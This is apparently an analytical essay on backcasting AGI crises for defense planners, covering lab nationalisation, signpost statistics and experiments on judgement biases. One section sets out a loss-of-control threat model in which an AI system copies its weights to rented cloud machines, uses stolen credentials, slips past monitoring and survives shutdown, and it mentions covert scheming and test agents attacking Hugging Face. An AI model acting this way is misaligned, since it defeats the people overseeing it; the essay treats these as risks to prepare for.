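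*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes crisis plans for an American government-led project, including one for "compelling evidence" that China has achieved AGI or is about to. Having such evidence is a different end state from China achieving AGI, because the evidence could be wrong. Working back from the evidence leads to its sources: intelligence reports, leaks and perhaps a Chinese bluff. A government might need that plan even if China is years away from AGI.

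### A nationalised lab

People use "nationalisation" for anything from a defense contract to outright seizure. A narrower version is:

> By 31 December 2029, the US government owns most of the voting shares of a company that has built one of the three most capable American models, or holds continuing legal power to decide both what that company trains and who may use its models.

Contracts and safety testing don't qualify, and neither do temporary limits on a model's release such as those Washington imposed in 2026. The steps, from last to first, are:

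1. The transfer takes effect, and no court has stopped it.
2. Officials have a legal instrument, which could be a new law, an emergency order under an old one, or a purchase that the owners accept.
3. The president or Congress decides to use it.
4. Someone persuades them that milder measures won't do.

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson 2026), an article from Marine Corps University Press, opens with a nationalisation scenario. OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026, companies sue to prevent a takeover, the Supreme Court permits seizure because of the threat to civilization, and the government uses emergency powers in 2027. Nationalisation could also happen without a breakthrough or a security crisis. A lab that had borrowed heavily and lost its investors could end up in government hands, as failing banks have. An analyst who watches only for security crises could therefore miss a nationalisation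 that starts in the credit markets.

The story also shows that one end state can lead to another. In 2030 the American AGI takes control of US defense systems, and China's AGI responds with an attack that ruins civilization. A planner who treats nationalising an AGI as the safe alternative to losing control of it should check whether doing so would also give the AGI access to more weapons.

Public advocacy is the easiest signpost to see and probably the least useful. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, in the form of a public-private partnership. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk about defense policy, Beall (2025) includes nationalisation among the drastic measures to take if necessary. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting doubted that a centralized, state-led project was feasible, because AI research is largely private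 and global. People would probably have this argument in most futures, including most of those in which the labs stay private. Draft legislation, government appointees on a lab's board, or a budget line for buying shares would be better evidence. A legal opinion on emergency seizure would be better still, but the government might keep it secret.

### A loss-of-control event

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, use the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. A version that someone could judge true or false is:

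> Before 31 December 2029, copies of an AI system run for at least 72 hours on computers its developer doesn't control, with no person directing them, after the developer has tried to stop them.

The words "with no person directing them" exclude an ordinary thief, and the 72-hour condition excludes an agent that breaks a rule and stops when someone notices. But the wording also excludes a slower failure that worried participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting, in which a system behaves badly over a long period in ways that are hard to detect or reverse. A model that quietly skewed its developer's research for a year on the developer's own machines would not count, so this kind of failure needs its own end state.

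The last necessary step is that the shutdown fails. Perhaps nobody can find all the copies, or the cloud company has no procedure for acting on weekends. Before that, the system obtained computers by paying for them or using stolen credentials, and moved its weights there. Earlier still, it had network access and the skill to use it, and monitoring didn't stop it in time. It also had some reason to act this way, perhaps a goal of its own or a badly specified task.

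Each of these steps suggests something to measure now:

- how often agents succeed in tests at copying themselves and obtaining computing power
- how much forbidden behavior the monitors catch
- how many hours a developer and a cloud company take to shut down a runaway system in a drill

The last of these requires no theory about what AI systems want, and a government could start on it immediately.

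Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, expects some warning before a bad outcome. In Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Barak works back from several such outcomes and argues that misalignment in present models is "bounded". The models cheat at a task or pursue it too eagerly, but they mostly don't pretend to do it while secretly pursuing something unrelated, so developers can use AI models to monitor one another. Barak accepts that secret scheming might emerge in more capable models and that tests for it will get harder. The warning signs are less reliable if a jump in capabilities produces a system that can already deceive its monitors than if capabilities grow gradually.

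Responding to such an event would also take many steps. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities against a set of AI crises and found that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them, with no substitute for any of the 12. If, for illustration, each one worked 90 percent of the time and failed independently of the others, the whole response would succeed 28 percent of the time. The research team made the ratings itself, with at most two per capability, so the count of 12 is very provisional.

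### What a signpost is worth

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, presents the attack as a real-world loss of control. Berlinski replies in *The Thought* that saying the system "went rogue" is misleading, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, lowered their usual tendency to refuse, and accidentally made some of the tasks impossible. For a forecaster, this disagreement matters less than how often such attacks would happen in a world where no loss-of-control event was on the way. There might be quite a few if companies regularly test hacking agents with the safeguards turned down.

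Bayes's rule makes this precise. Let N be the end state and S the signpost:

P(N | S) = P(S | N) × P(N) / [P(S | N) × P(N) + P(S | not N) × P(not N)]

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose nationalisation has a prior probability of 10 percent and a certain signpost has a 90 percent chance of appearing if nationalisation is coming. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 100 lead to nationalisation, and the signpost appears in 90 of them. If the signpost has a 60 percent chance of appearing when nationalisation isn't coming, it also appears in 540 of the other 900 futures. Of the 630 futures with the signpost, 90 lead to nationalisation, so seeing it raises an analyst's estimate only from 10 percent to 14 percent. If that chance is just 5 percent, the signpost appears in 45 of the 900, and the estimate rises to 67 percent.

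| Chance of the signpost without nationalisation | Estimate after seeing it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 5% | 67% |
| 1% | 91% |

The first number is 90 percent in every row, and it is the only one of the two that a backcast from nationalisation can supply. An analyst who has spent a month on that path may have good grounds for it. To get the other number, someone has to study the futures in which the labs stay private and estimate how often the same event occurs in them. Congressional hearings on AI companies, for example, would be as natural after a data breach or an election as before a nationalisation.

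Analysts can also easily overcount weak signposts. Suppose five appear, each 90 percent likely with nationalisation and 60 percent likely without it. If they are independent of one another both with and without nationalisation, the estimate rises to 46 percent. If all five have a single cause, such as a general rise in public worry about AI, they count as one signpost and the estimate should stay at 14 percent. Signposts from a single backcast will often share causes, because the analyst wrote them as parts of one story.

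A missing signpost can be more informative than one that appears. If the signpost in the 60 percent case has not appeared by its deadline, the probability of nationalisation falls from 10 percent to about 3 percent. If the signpost is a necessary step that nobody could have hidden, its absence after the deadline rules out the end state by that date. Ruling out end states this way is probably the best use of a backcast in forecasting, though it depends on the step really being necessary.

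### Planning without a forecast

Defense planners may not need the probability. Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, argues that long-term predictions in national security will probably prove wrong however credible they look, and that the Pentagon should plan accordingly. The Pentagon designed its tanks and armored vehicles to fight the Soviet Union, then used them in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the Abrams tank burned too much fuel for the local supply lines and roadside bombs were a serious danger. Danzig recommends faster decisions, factories that can switch products, adaptable and shorter-lived equipment, and competition between different designs. He also recommends delaying some decisions until more is known.

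The Pentagon's purchase of mine-resistant vehicles (MRAPs) is good evidence for the point about speed. All the main kinds of roadside bomb were apparent in Iraq by 2005, and bombs caused between 50 and 80 percent of American deaths there from mid-2005 to early 2008. The Pentagon took more than two years to act on the request for MRAPs, partly because service leaders hoped that such wars would be short. The threat was already known by then, so a better forecasting office wouldn't have fixed the delay.

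Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, apply similar reasoning to AGI. They say nobody can know AI's exact trajectory, so leaders should be ready to adapt to events that could come this decade, whether or not they are bullish about the technology. They cite the attacks of September 11, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Policymakers could see many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the most challenging forms they might take, and then had to improvise. The examples show that planners neglect hard cases, but not how many other hard cases a government would have had to plan for to include those three.

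How far this argument goes depends partly on what the preparation costs. Suppose a contingency plan costs $50 million and would save $10 billion if the event happened. The plan is worth having if the event's probability is above 0.5 percent, so officials who put the probability at 2 percent and 20 percent can agree to write it. A $5 billion program with the same benefit is worth having only if the probability is above 50 percent, so the same officials would be right to turn it down. Officials therefore need a forecast only when preparation is expensive. Plans, drills and legal authorities are mostly cheap, but they take a long time to produce, and RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* concludes that governments have to develop them long before a crisis.

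In RAND's review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues recommend contingency plans for near-term AGI, with concrete triggers for reassessment. For example, they say officials should revisit any plan that assumes a long timeline once AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own, or once it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The best models' task horizon was about a working week in November 2026, so the first trigger may be close. They also suggest asking conditional questions, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20 percent chance can infer very little about whether a given policy would change that chance.

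Supporters of planning without prediction disagree about how specific the plans should be. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* calls for plans as detailed as the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American plan for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. Danzig's argument instead supports equipment and procedures that suit many situations. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends avoiding disaster and keeping options open whatever course AGI takes. Mengesha and colleagues cite a case in favor of generality. Britain planned for nearly the right end state, since pandemic influenza topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations didn't allow for spread by people without symptoms, and they failed against COVID-19.

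A mixture seems best. A detailed end state is a very good way to discover that nobody has the authority to order a cloud company to shut down a customer's machines. The government can then create an authority that also works against a criminal botnet.

### Who picks the end state

The calculation about cheap plans assumes that someone has already listed the events worth planning for. Danzig recognizes that choosing these events is difficult, and quotes RAND analysts who found the choice of any small number of scenarios "ultimately arbitrary". He adds that scenarios help test strategies but don't supply them.

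The choice of which outcomes to assume tends to follow recent fears. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency derived a national list of needed capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, and Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism, which skewed the list. Each scenario may have been reasonable by itself. Working back carefully from all 15 would not have revealed the bias, because it came from which scenarios were chosen.

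Some outcomes are also hard to choose as end states because they have no clear boundary. Barak guesses that if AGI turns out badly, it will most likely be a "hot mess", in which many small failures add up and nobody can point to one event or cause. This is almost the opposite of an end state that reasonable people can judge true or false. Analysts who insist on precision will tend to study seizures, thefts and escapes, and neglect slow decline. It's not obvious how to fix this. Analysts could set thresholds for a decline, such as a level of unemployment or the number of court rulings that agencies ignore, but they would then have to justify those thresholds.

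Dave Snowden, a management theorist who works on complexity, raises a more general objection to the idea of a fixed goal. In a 2012 post titled *Backcasting*, he calls the method teleological because the planner defines an ideal end state and then tries to close the gap between it and the present. He says backcasting assumes causality, as forecasting does, and notes that its users often work on problems such as energy, where engineers can determine objectively whether the steps are feasible. The implied criticism is that backcasting should do worse where nobody can determine feasibility objectively. A complex system has many actors who respond to one another and to the plan, so it may not have a stable path to any particular goal.

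Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* argues that conventional strategic frameworks can't contain or manage AGI. That would be a problem for both forecasts and backcasts, so it isn't a reason to prefer either.

Danzig's account of the 2000 presidential election better illustrates the complexity problem. A Florida county official with poor eyesight approved a confusing ballot, and about 2,000 people who meant to vote for Al Gore voted for Pat Buchanan. As a result, Gore lost Florida and the presidency, and Danzig doubts that Gore would have invaded Iraq. No analyst in 1999 who worked back from an American war in Iraq would have listed ballot design. It also wasn't a necessary step in the sense defined above, because Bush could have won in other ways. Analysts can use backcasting to identify what every path to the war needs, such as troops in the region and a decision to use them, but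 they can't use backcasting or trend projection to identify the accidents that determine which path events follow.

The objection seems strongest against normative backcasting, where planners commit money to one route. It is weaker when the end state is a disaster and the analyst only wants ways to prevent it. Even then, a rival who can't buy chips may rent them abroad, and the signposts chosen earlier will be out of date.

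### Several end states and a check in the forward direction

The usual answer to the problem of choosing an end state is to use more of them. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures. Barak's practical reason is that a remedy for one bad outcome can worsen another. Restricting advanced models to the government and a few trusted companies may reduce the risk of a catastrophic attack, but it also concentrates power. An analyst who works back only from the attack will miss that concentration of power.

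Mengesha and colleagues try to make the selection of scenarios less subjective. They take four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and in cyber attacks. For each class, they choose three yes-or-no dimensions in advance, such as whether the harm is intended, and collect one scenario for each of the eight combinations. In their pilot, the scenarios within a class differed from one another about as much as the classes did. If that holds up, a government that has planned for one loss-of-control event can't assume it has covered the others. The ranking of capabilities stayed much the same under most decision rules, with the ability to mobilize institutions and to act jointly with other countries near the top. But when the team counted only capabilities that would be decisive, mobilizing institutions counted for almost nothing and containing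 deployed systems ranked first.

The team still had to choose the dimensions, and it concedes that its scenarios fit rapid AI progress better than slow progress. But readers can see which dimensions it used and argue for others, which was much harder with a list of 15 disasters.

Working back from several end states also helps analysts assess signposts, provided some of those end states are uneventful. An analyst who wants to know how often congressional hearings occur without nationalisation can work back from a 2029 in which the labs are private and prosperous, and check whether hearings appear on that path too. Threatcasting workshops, in which participants work back from imagined attacks, commonly use only disasters, which rules out this comparison.

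The remaining safeguard is to run each path forward. Hines and colleagues, working with the US Forest Service, started from three scenarios for North American forests in 2090: a collapse, a high-tech transformation and a cultural one. They wanted versions for 2035 that would be more useful to planners. For each scenario, they took 12 drivers, such as the economy, technology and temperature, and asked what state each driver would be in by 2060 if the 2090 scenario came true, and then by 2035. Next they worked forward, checking whether each driver could plausibly move from its 2035 state to its 2060 state and on to 2090. They adjusted whatever didn't fit, compared the three paths to keep them distinct, and wrote the 2035 scenarios from the results.

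Going driver by driver is laborious, but it forces the analyst to say what happens to things the main story leaves out. The temperature rows suggest that it doesn't catch everything. By 2035 the world is 2.5°C warmer in the collapse scenario and 1.2°C warmer in the cultural scenario. The planet has been warming by 0.2 to 0.3°C a decade, so two paths from the same present could hardly be that far apart so soon. The driver-by-driver check started from 2035 and didn't cover the years leading up to it. Those years matter most to a defense analyst, so a forward check of an AGI scenario should begin with today's chips, laws and models.

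Hines and colleagues say it isn't yet clear how useful their scenarios will be in practice. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* offers some informal support for checking forward. It reports that some policy proposals looked great until the writers traced their effects through a scenario, and then it was hard to tell whether the proposals would help or do harm.

Checking the nationalisation path forward reveals alternatives that the backward version leaves out because the analyst already knew where the path was going. Once officials believe that existing rules aren't enough, they could seize a lab, but they could also pass a licensing law, buy a minority stake, sign a large contract or do nothing until after an election. Each alternative lowers the probability of nationalisation, and each would produce many of the same hearings and leaks. It would help to have people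 who didn't write the path do the forward check, since they should be less exposed to the explanation effect.

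## Experiments: what assuming an outcome does to judgement

Psychologists have studied the explanation effect since the 1970s, usually by asking students to explain an election, a ball game or a stranger's life. Other researchers have tested whether assuming an outcome helps people find risks or make more realistic plans. In most of these studies, researchers randomly assigned people to a method and compared the results. Almost nobody has done this with backcasting at the scale governments use.

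### Imagining that a plan has failed

A 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people who treated an event as certain listed about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who treated it as merely possible. The researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. The psychologist Gary Klein cited the paper for the claim, often repeated by advocates of backward thinking, that it makes people 30 percent better at identifying the reasons for an outcome. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, the paper's finding was narrower than that. The increase came from treating the event as certain, and looking back on it instead of forward to it made little difference. An analyst could therefore get the same benefit without working backward, by writing "a rival will certainly have AGI in 2029" at the top of a page and asking why.

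Klein used the claim to promote the premortem. A team's leader announces that its plan has failed spectacularly, and each member privately writes down every reason they can think of. The team then collects the reasons one at a time and revises the plan. The premortem resembles the CIA's "What If?" analysis, but it assumes only that the team's own plan failed, in any way. *Plan like a Stoic* (From the Green Notebook, 2020) notes that an Army school at Fort Leavenworth includes the technique in its Red Team Handbook.

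In one of Klein's military examples, a team was developing algorithms for air-campaign planners. During the premortem, a previously silent member revealed that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on field laptops. This person already knew about the problem, so the exercise probably helped by making it polite to mention rather than by improving anyone's foresight.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem on 178 university students, who assessed a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu under five conditions. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. Confidence also recovered most in the premortem group once the students had proposed solutions. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reports a follow-up with 53 students and a cybersecurity plan, in which imagining failure reduced confidence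 more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task. Nobody carried out the plans in either experiment, so the results don't show whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

A 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues, which Collins also describes, comes closer to a real test. Teams of four to six, made up of 101 experienced program managers and engineers in total, had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. Some teams ran a premortem and others brainstormed. A panel of senior faculty judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. The premortem teams were also better at spotting risks that people had missed in the historical case behind the scenario. There were only about 20 teams, and brainstorming isn't a strong method to compare against, but the participants were professionals and the exercise had a known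 answer.

People who imagine failure may also make excuses for it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who did a premortem were less confident than those who imagined success, but they blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. They were also no more likely to do anything to improve their results. An agency that imagines losing an AGI race might likewise blame Chinese espionage and say very little about its own procurement rules.

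*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) also found that teams often didn't act on the problems they identified. Ten teams, with 68 members in total, came up with an average of 17.8 reasons their games might fail and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet few teams scaled back their designs. Because all ten teams did the premortem, the study can't show whether they would have scaled back even less without it.

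### Planning backward from a deadline

A premortem assumes an outcome but doesn't require anyone to work back from it step by step. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) tested working backward in steps in *Backward planning*, which they describe as the first empirical study of the method, and traced the idea to Lovins and Robinson. They randomly assigned people to plan a task backward from its completion, forward from the present, or in no specified order. Everyone then predicted how long before the deadline they would finish.

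| Task | Participants | Backward | Forward | No specified order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready for a date (imagined) | 232 students | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Writing a major paper (imagined) | 136 students | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| Own project, due within a month | 147 students | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| Own project, due within two weeks | 187 online workers | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

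In all four studies, backward planners expected to finish closer to the deadline than forward planners did. This matters because people usually finish later than they predict, an error known as the planning fallacy. People didn't tend to underestimate their hours of work, and planning direction didn't reliably change those estimates. Wiese and colleagues infer that backward planners allowed more time for interruptions and competing demands.

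Only the last study checked predictions against results. Among people who finished their projects, backward planners finished an average of 0.18 days later than they predicted, compared with 1.93 days for forward planners and 1.21 for people with no specified order. Wiese and colleagues credit the improvement to later predictions, but the averages only partly support this. Backward planners predicted finishing 2.82 days before the deadline, close to the 3.00 days predicted by people with no specified order. These two groups differed more in when they actually finished, 2.64 days early compared with 1.79. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so it may have been chance, or planning backward may have helped people get the work done. The comparison also leaves out 36 people who answered the follow-up but hadn't finished, and who were probably among the most overoptimistic.

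The evidence about why backward planning works is weaker still. Wiese and colleagues pool their four studies and conclude that backward planners anticipate more obstacles and list more steps. But the effect sizes they give for the fourth study almost exactly match those for the first on all six measures, which looks like a copying error. The fourth study's own results imply an effect on obstacles about a third as large as the one they give. In both studies of real projects, the effect on obstacles was too small to distinguish from chance.

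Anchoring might explain part of the result. Backward planners start from the deadline, and their predictions end up closer to it. Wiese and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people predicted earlier completion when the experimenter suggested today's date as a starting point than when they started from the deadline. They doubt anchoring is the whole explanation, because their own participants wrote out a full plan before making a prediction.

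A pull towards the end date helps a defense analyst only if the analyst would otherwise predict dates that are too early, but the dates in many forecasts of AI progress have recently been too late. An analyst who works back from a rival's AGI in 2029 and puts each step too close to 2029 will look for the data center after the rival has built it. The students were also planning their own work, with a real deadline and familiar steps, whereas an analyst has to guess the rival's steps and has usually made up the date.

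### The explanation effect

In 1977 Ross, Lepper and colleagues asked people to read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and explain why a patient might later have committed suicide, for example, or contributed to the Peace Corps. The readers knew the event was hypothetical but still judged it more likely after explaining it, as Hirt and Markman (1995) recount in *Multiple Explanation*.

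Hirt and Markman's own first experiment resembles intelligence work more closely, because the evidence was ambiguous. They gave 307 students the records of one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, including four answers from each on a test of risk-taking. Each firefighter had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the records showed no relationship between risk-taking and success. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, and others why they might make worse ones.

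A short writing task led students with identical files to opposite conclusions. Students who explained nothing estimated the correlation between risk-taking and success at 0.32 on average. Those who had explained a positive relationship estimated 0.65, and those who had explained a negative one estimated -0.17. All of them were about equally confident.

Koehler's review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), offers a reason why explaining a possible outcome makes people more confident in it. To explain the outcome, they temporarily assume it's true, which changes what evidence they look for and how they interpret it. They ask how well the evidence fits the assumed outcome and neglect how well it fits the alternatives. The same neglect makes a signpost look like strong evidence for one outcome when it fits others about as well. By this account, any task that requires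 people to treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it.

Imagining an outcome may be enough to make it seem more likely, even without explaining it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. Asking some students to explain the result as well made no difference. Carroll ran a similar experiment with 93 students and a college football team. Imagining a good season made students more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game but didn't change their predictions of the team's record, so the effect can vary even between similar questions in one experiment.

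If imagining an outcome is enough to shift judgement, as Carroll's result suggests, a forward scenario that leads to a single vivid ending could affect its readers as much as a backcast affects its writer. A plain trend line should have less of this effect, since nobody has to imagine the world at the end of it. No published study appears to have compared all three methods on the same question.

Explaining a failure makes it seem more likely, so the drop in confidence after a premortem may simply be the explanation effect applied to a bad outcome. That bias can be useful, because people are usually overconfident about their own plans and the two errors partly cancel. For AGI, nobody knows whether the analyst's first estimate is too high or too low, so the bias may not correct it. The students who imagined a Carter victory moved in the right direction only because the experimenters happened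 to give them the actual winner.

### Detail makes an outcome look likelier

In July 1982, seven months after Poland's government declared martial law, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year.

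The probability of both events can't be higher than the probability of a suspension of relations alone, because every future with both events includes a suspension. But the forecasters' average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14 percent for the suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman, who published the result in 1983, called this the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe.

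This is good evidence that professional forecasters can find a detailed path more convincing than the bare outcome it leads to. It's less clear which group made the bigger mistake. Forecasters who saw only the diplomatic break might not have thought of Poland, in which case their 0.14 percent was too low and the others learned of a real danger from the scenario. Finding such dangers is one of the main purposes of a backcast. An analyst who finds a new path should probably raise the estimate for the end state a little, and then give the path a lower probability than the end state. The Istanbul forecasters couldn't make that comparison because nobody saw both questions.

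Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, found a related problem when experts considered several futures. In exercises reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he had experts break broad possible futures for Canada (including Quebec's secession) and Japan into more specific scenarios and judge how likely each was. As they did so, the probabilities they assigned rose until those for mutually exclusive futures totaled more than 100 percent.

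The exercise had the most effect on the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and are comfortable with exceptions. They could easily imagine how each scenario might happen, so they gave each one too much credit. "Hedgehogs", who interpret most events through one big idea, were less affected because they rejected most of the scenarios that didn't fit their theory. Foxes were the better forecasters in the main part of Tetlock's research, but an agency that recruits open-minded analysts for a scenario exercise may be choosing the people the exercise will mislead most.

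Suppose an analyst works through four futures for the leading American AI labs and gives them probabilities of 50, 35, 25 and 20 percent, which add up to 130. Dividing each by 1.3 brings the total to 100, but assumes that the exercise inflated all four in proportion. If it inflated the most dramatic future more than the others, its probability will still be too high. It would be safer for the analyst to also write down estimates before the exercise and justify every change.

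### Explaining a second outcome

The best-tested remedy for the explanation effect is to explain another outcome before making a judgement. In the firefighter experiment, Hirt and Markman had some students explain two of the three possible relationships. For every pair, the average estimate of the correlation was between 0.26 and 0.33, close to the 0.32 from students who had explained nothing, and the order of the explanations made no difference.

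A second explanation removed the bias even when it wasn't the opposite of the first. In another of their experiments, people who explained a team's big win and then a narrower win by the same team also returned to unbiased estimates, although they still mostly remembered facts that favored that team. Hirt and Markman conclude that explaining a second outcome reminds people that the result is uncertain, so they start thinking of other possibilities themselves. The students' written reasons support this, since those who had explained two relationships often mentioned the third as well.

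Their third experiment shows when the remedy fails. In the spring of 1993, they gave 115 baseball fans detailed information on the seven teams in the National League East. Some fans explained how the Montreal Expos might have won the division, and some then did the same for another team. One of the other teams was the Florida Marlins, a new club that almost everyone expected to finish last.

| Winners the fans explained | Average probability for the Expos |
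|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos | 69% |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then a team of their choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64% |

Explaining a Marlins victory left nearly all of the bias in place. Likewise, a second backcast from an outcome nobody takes seriously would satisfy a rule that requires an alternative but do almost nothing to correct the estimate. If an analyst has worked back from the nationalisation of a lab, a useful second backcast might start from a licensing law or from labs that remain private and profitable.

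Asking people for too many arguments against an outcome can also make it seem more likely. In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, Sanna and Schwarz (2004) had students list either 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure, before a real exam or just after learning their grades. Listing 3 ways to succeed had much the same effect as listing 12 ways to fail. Students seem to take the difficulty of thinking of 12 ways to fail as a sign that failure is unlikely. Similarly, an analyst who has to list many reasons why a rival won't reach AGI might become more convinced that it will.

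In the baseball study, even the fans who explained nothing seem to have overestimated the Expos' chances. They gave the team a 46 percent chance, although on average they ranked the Phillies slightly ahead. If the Phillies' chance was at least as high, the two teams would have at least 92 percent between them, leaving at most 8 percent for the other five, four of which the fans considered fairly plausible. Asking only about the Expos may have been enough to inflate the estimate. A remedy that returns people to the control group's estimate therefore removes the effect of the explanation task, but the estimate can still be too high.

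This may also reconcile Hirt and Markman with Tetlock. Explaining a second outcome reduced the estimate for the Expos, but nobody had to give probabilities for all seven teams. Tetlock's experts judged a full set of futures, and the inflation showed in their totals. An analyst who works back from several end states should get some protection against fixating on one, but still has to make the probabilities add up.

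### Wording effects in surveys of AI researchers

The clearest randomised evidence about judgements of AGI comes from varying the wording of survey questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reports on a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Respondents asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave a median date of 2047, while those asked when every occupation would be fully automatable gave a median date of 2116.

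Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to deployment, but respondents were instructed to consider feasibility, not adoption. The gap is also hard to defend logically. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply in 2047, every occupation is automatable by then. As in the Istanbul experiment, different people answered the two questions, so no one had to reconcile the answers.

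The earlier questions may explain some of the gap. Respondents in the occupation group first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. This could have brought to mind difficult cases that the phrase "every task" didn't. If so, detail made the outcome look further away here but likelier in the Istanbul experiment. The effect may depend on whether the details are causes of the outcome or obstacles to it. An analyst can include either in a backcast, but someone who has agreed to explain how an outcome happened will mostly look for causes.

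The survey also asked some respondents how likely the milestone was by certain years, and asked others for the years by which it would reach certain probabilities. People given fixed years tend to give answers that imply later dates. Sarma and colleagues report that framing effects of this kind can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. Asking "how likely is AGI by 2029?" therefore influences the answer before anyone writes a scenario.

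The survey doesn't show how scenarios affect forecasts. As of 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to read or write an AGI scenario and then compared their forecasts. Such an experiment wouldn't be difficult to run. Researchers could randomly assign analysts to work back from a Chinese lead in 2029, work back from a 2029 without AGI, project a trend forward, or do something unrelated, and then ask them all the same questions. Until someone does this, we can only guess how a scenario such as *AI 2027* affects its readers' forecasts from experiments on elections and ball games.

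### Anchors in forward projection

In their best-known anchoring experiment, from 1974, Tversky and Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65. People watched it spin and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. If an obviously irrelevant number can shift estimates, a credible one, such as the latest benchmark result or an official forecast, presumably can too.

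The experiments by Wiese and colleagues give some evidence that forward planning has its own bias. Forward planners and people given no specified order made similar predictions, probably because most people plan forward unless told otherwise, and both groups were too optimistic. Wiese and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes this optimism to the stories people tell themselves about a task, which run smoothly from the first step to the last and leave out possible interruptions. Adding detail to the plan sometimes makes the optimism worse. A forward scenario about a government AGI program could easily have this problem, since its writer moves from approval to construction to training and may not consider interruptions such as a lawsuit that stops work for a year.

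A calculated projection also depends on its starting value, but an analyst can calculate how much an error in that value would change the date. That isn't possible when an analyst has read that the median expert expects AGI in 2047 and adjusts from there by feel. Trend projections also involve judgement, mostly about which years to fit, and an analyst who has already published a late date has a reason to prefer the slower, longer trend. That would also be anchoring, although none of these experiments tested it.

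Official forecasts make particularly poor anchors when they move quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. A department that based a ten-year plan on the 2022 survey would have had an outdated number before it finished the plan.

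Forward planners have one well-supported remedy, which is to start from the record of similar projects instead of the plan for the current one. Wiese and colleagues cite research in which this approach reduced delays and cost overruns in large construction projects, and another study in which it removed the bias from predictions about small personal tasks. But it requires a set of comparable projects. An analyst can use the records of many data centers to estimate how long the next one will take to build. No such set exists for AGI, so the remedy helps with the individual steps and much less with the end state.

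The experiments give more direct evidence against backcasting from a single outcome than against trend projection. The explanation studies changed people's beliefs by having them explain an assumed outcome, which is almost exactly what such a backcast does. Forward scenarios fall in between, depending on how many endings they have. Analysts can also become attached to a number from a trend projection, but the next measurement will test that number, while a story about 2029 might go untested for years.

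### From students to defense analysts

Expertise probably reduces the explanation effect. Among the baseball fans who explained only an Expos victory, those who knew more about baseball gave lower estimates, with a correlation of -0.41. That group had only about 19 people, so the figure is imprecise, but Hirt and Markman found a similar pattern in another of their experiments and in earlier work. However, the forecasters in Istanbul and Tetlock's experts were professionals, and they still made serious errors.

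Baseball fans also draw on having seen many seasons. A China analyst may know a great deal about chip factories and party politics, which should help with many steps in a backcast, but nobody has seen a country reach AGI. When judging the end state itself, even an experienced analyst may be more like a student than a baseball fan.

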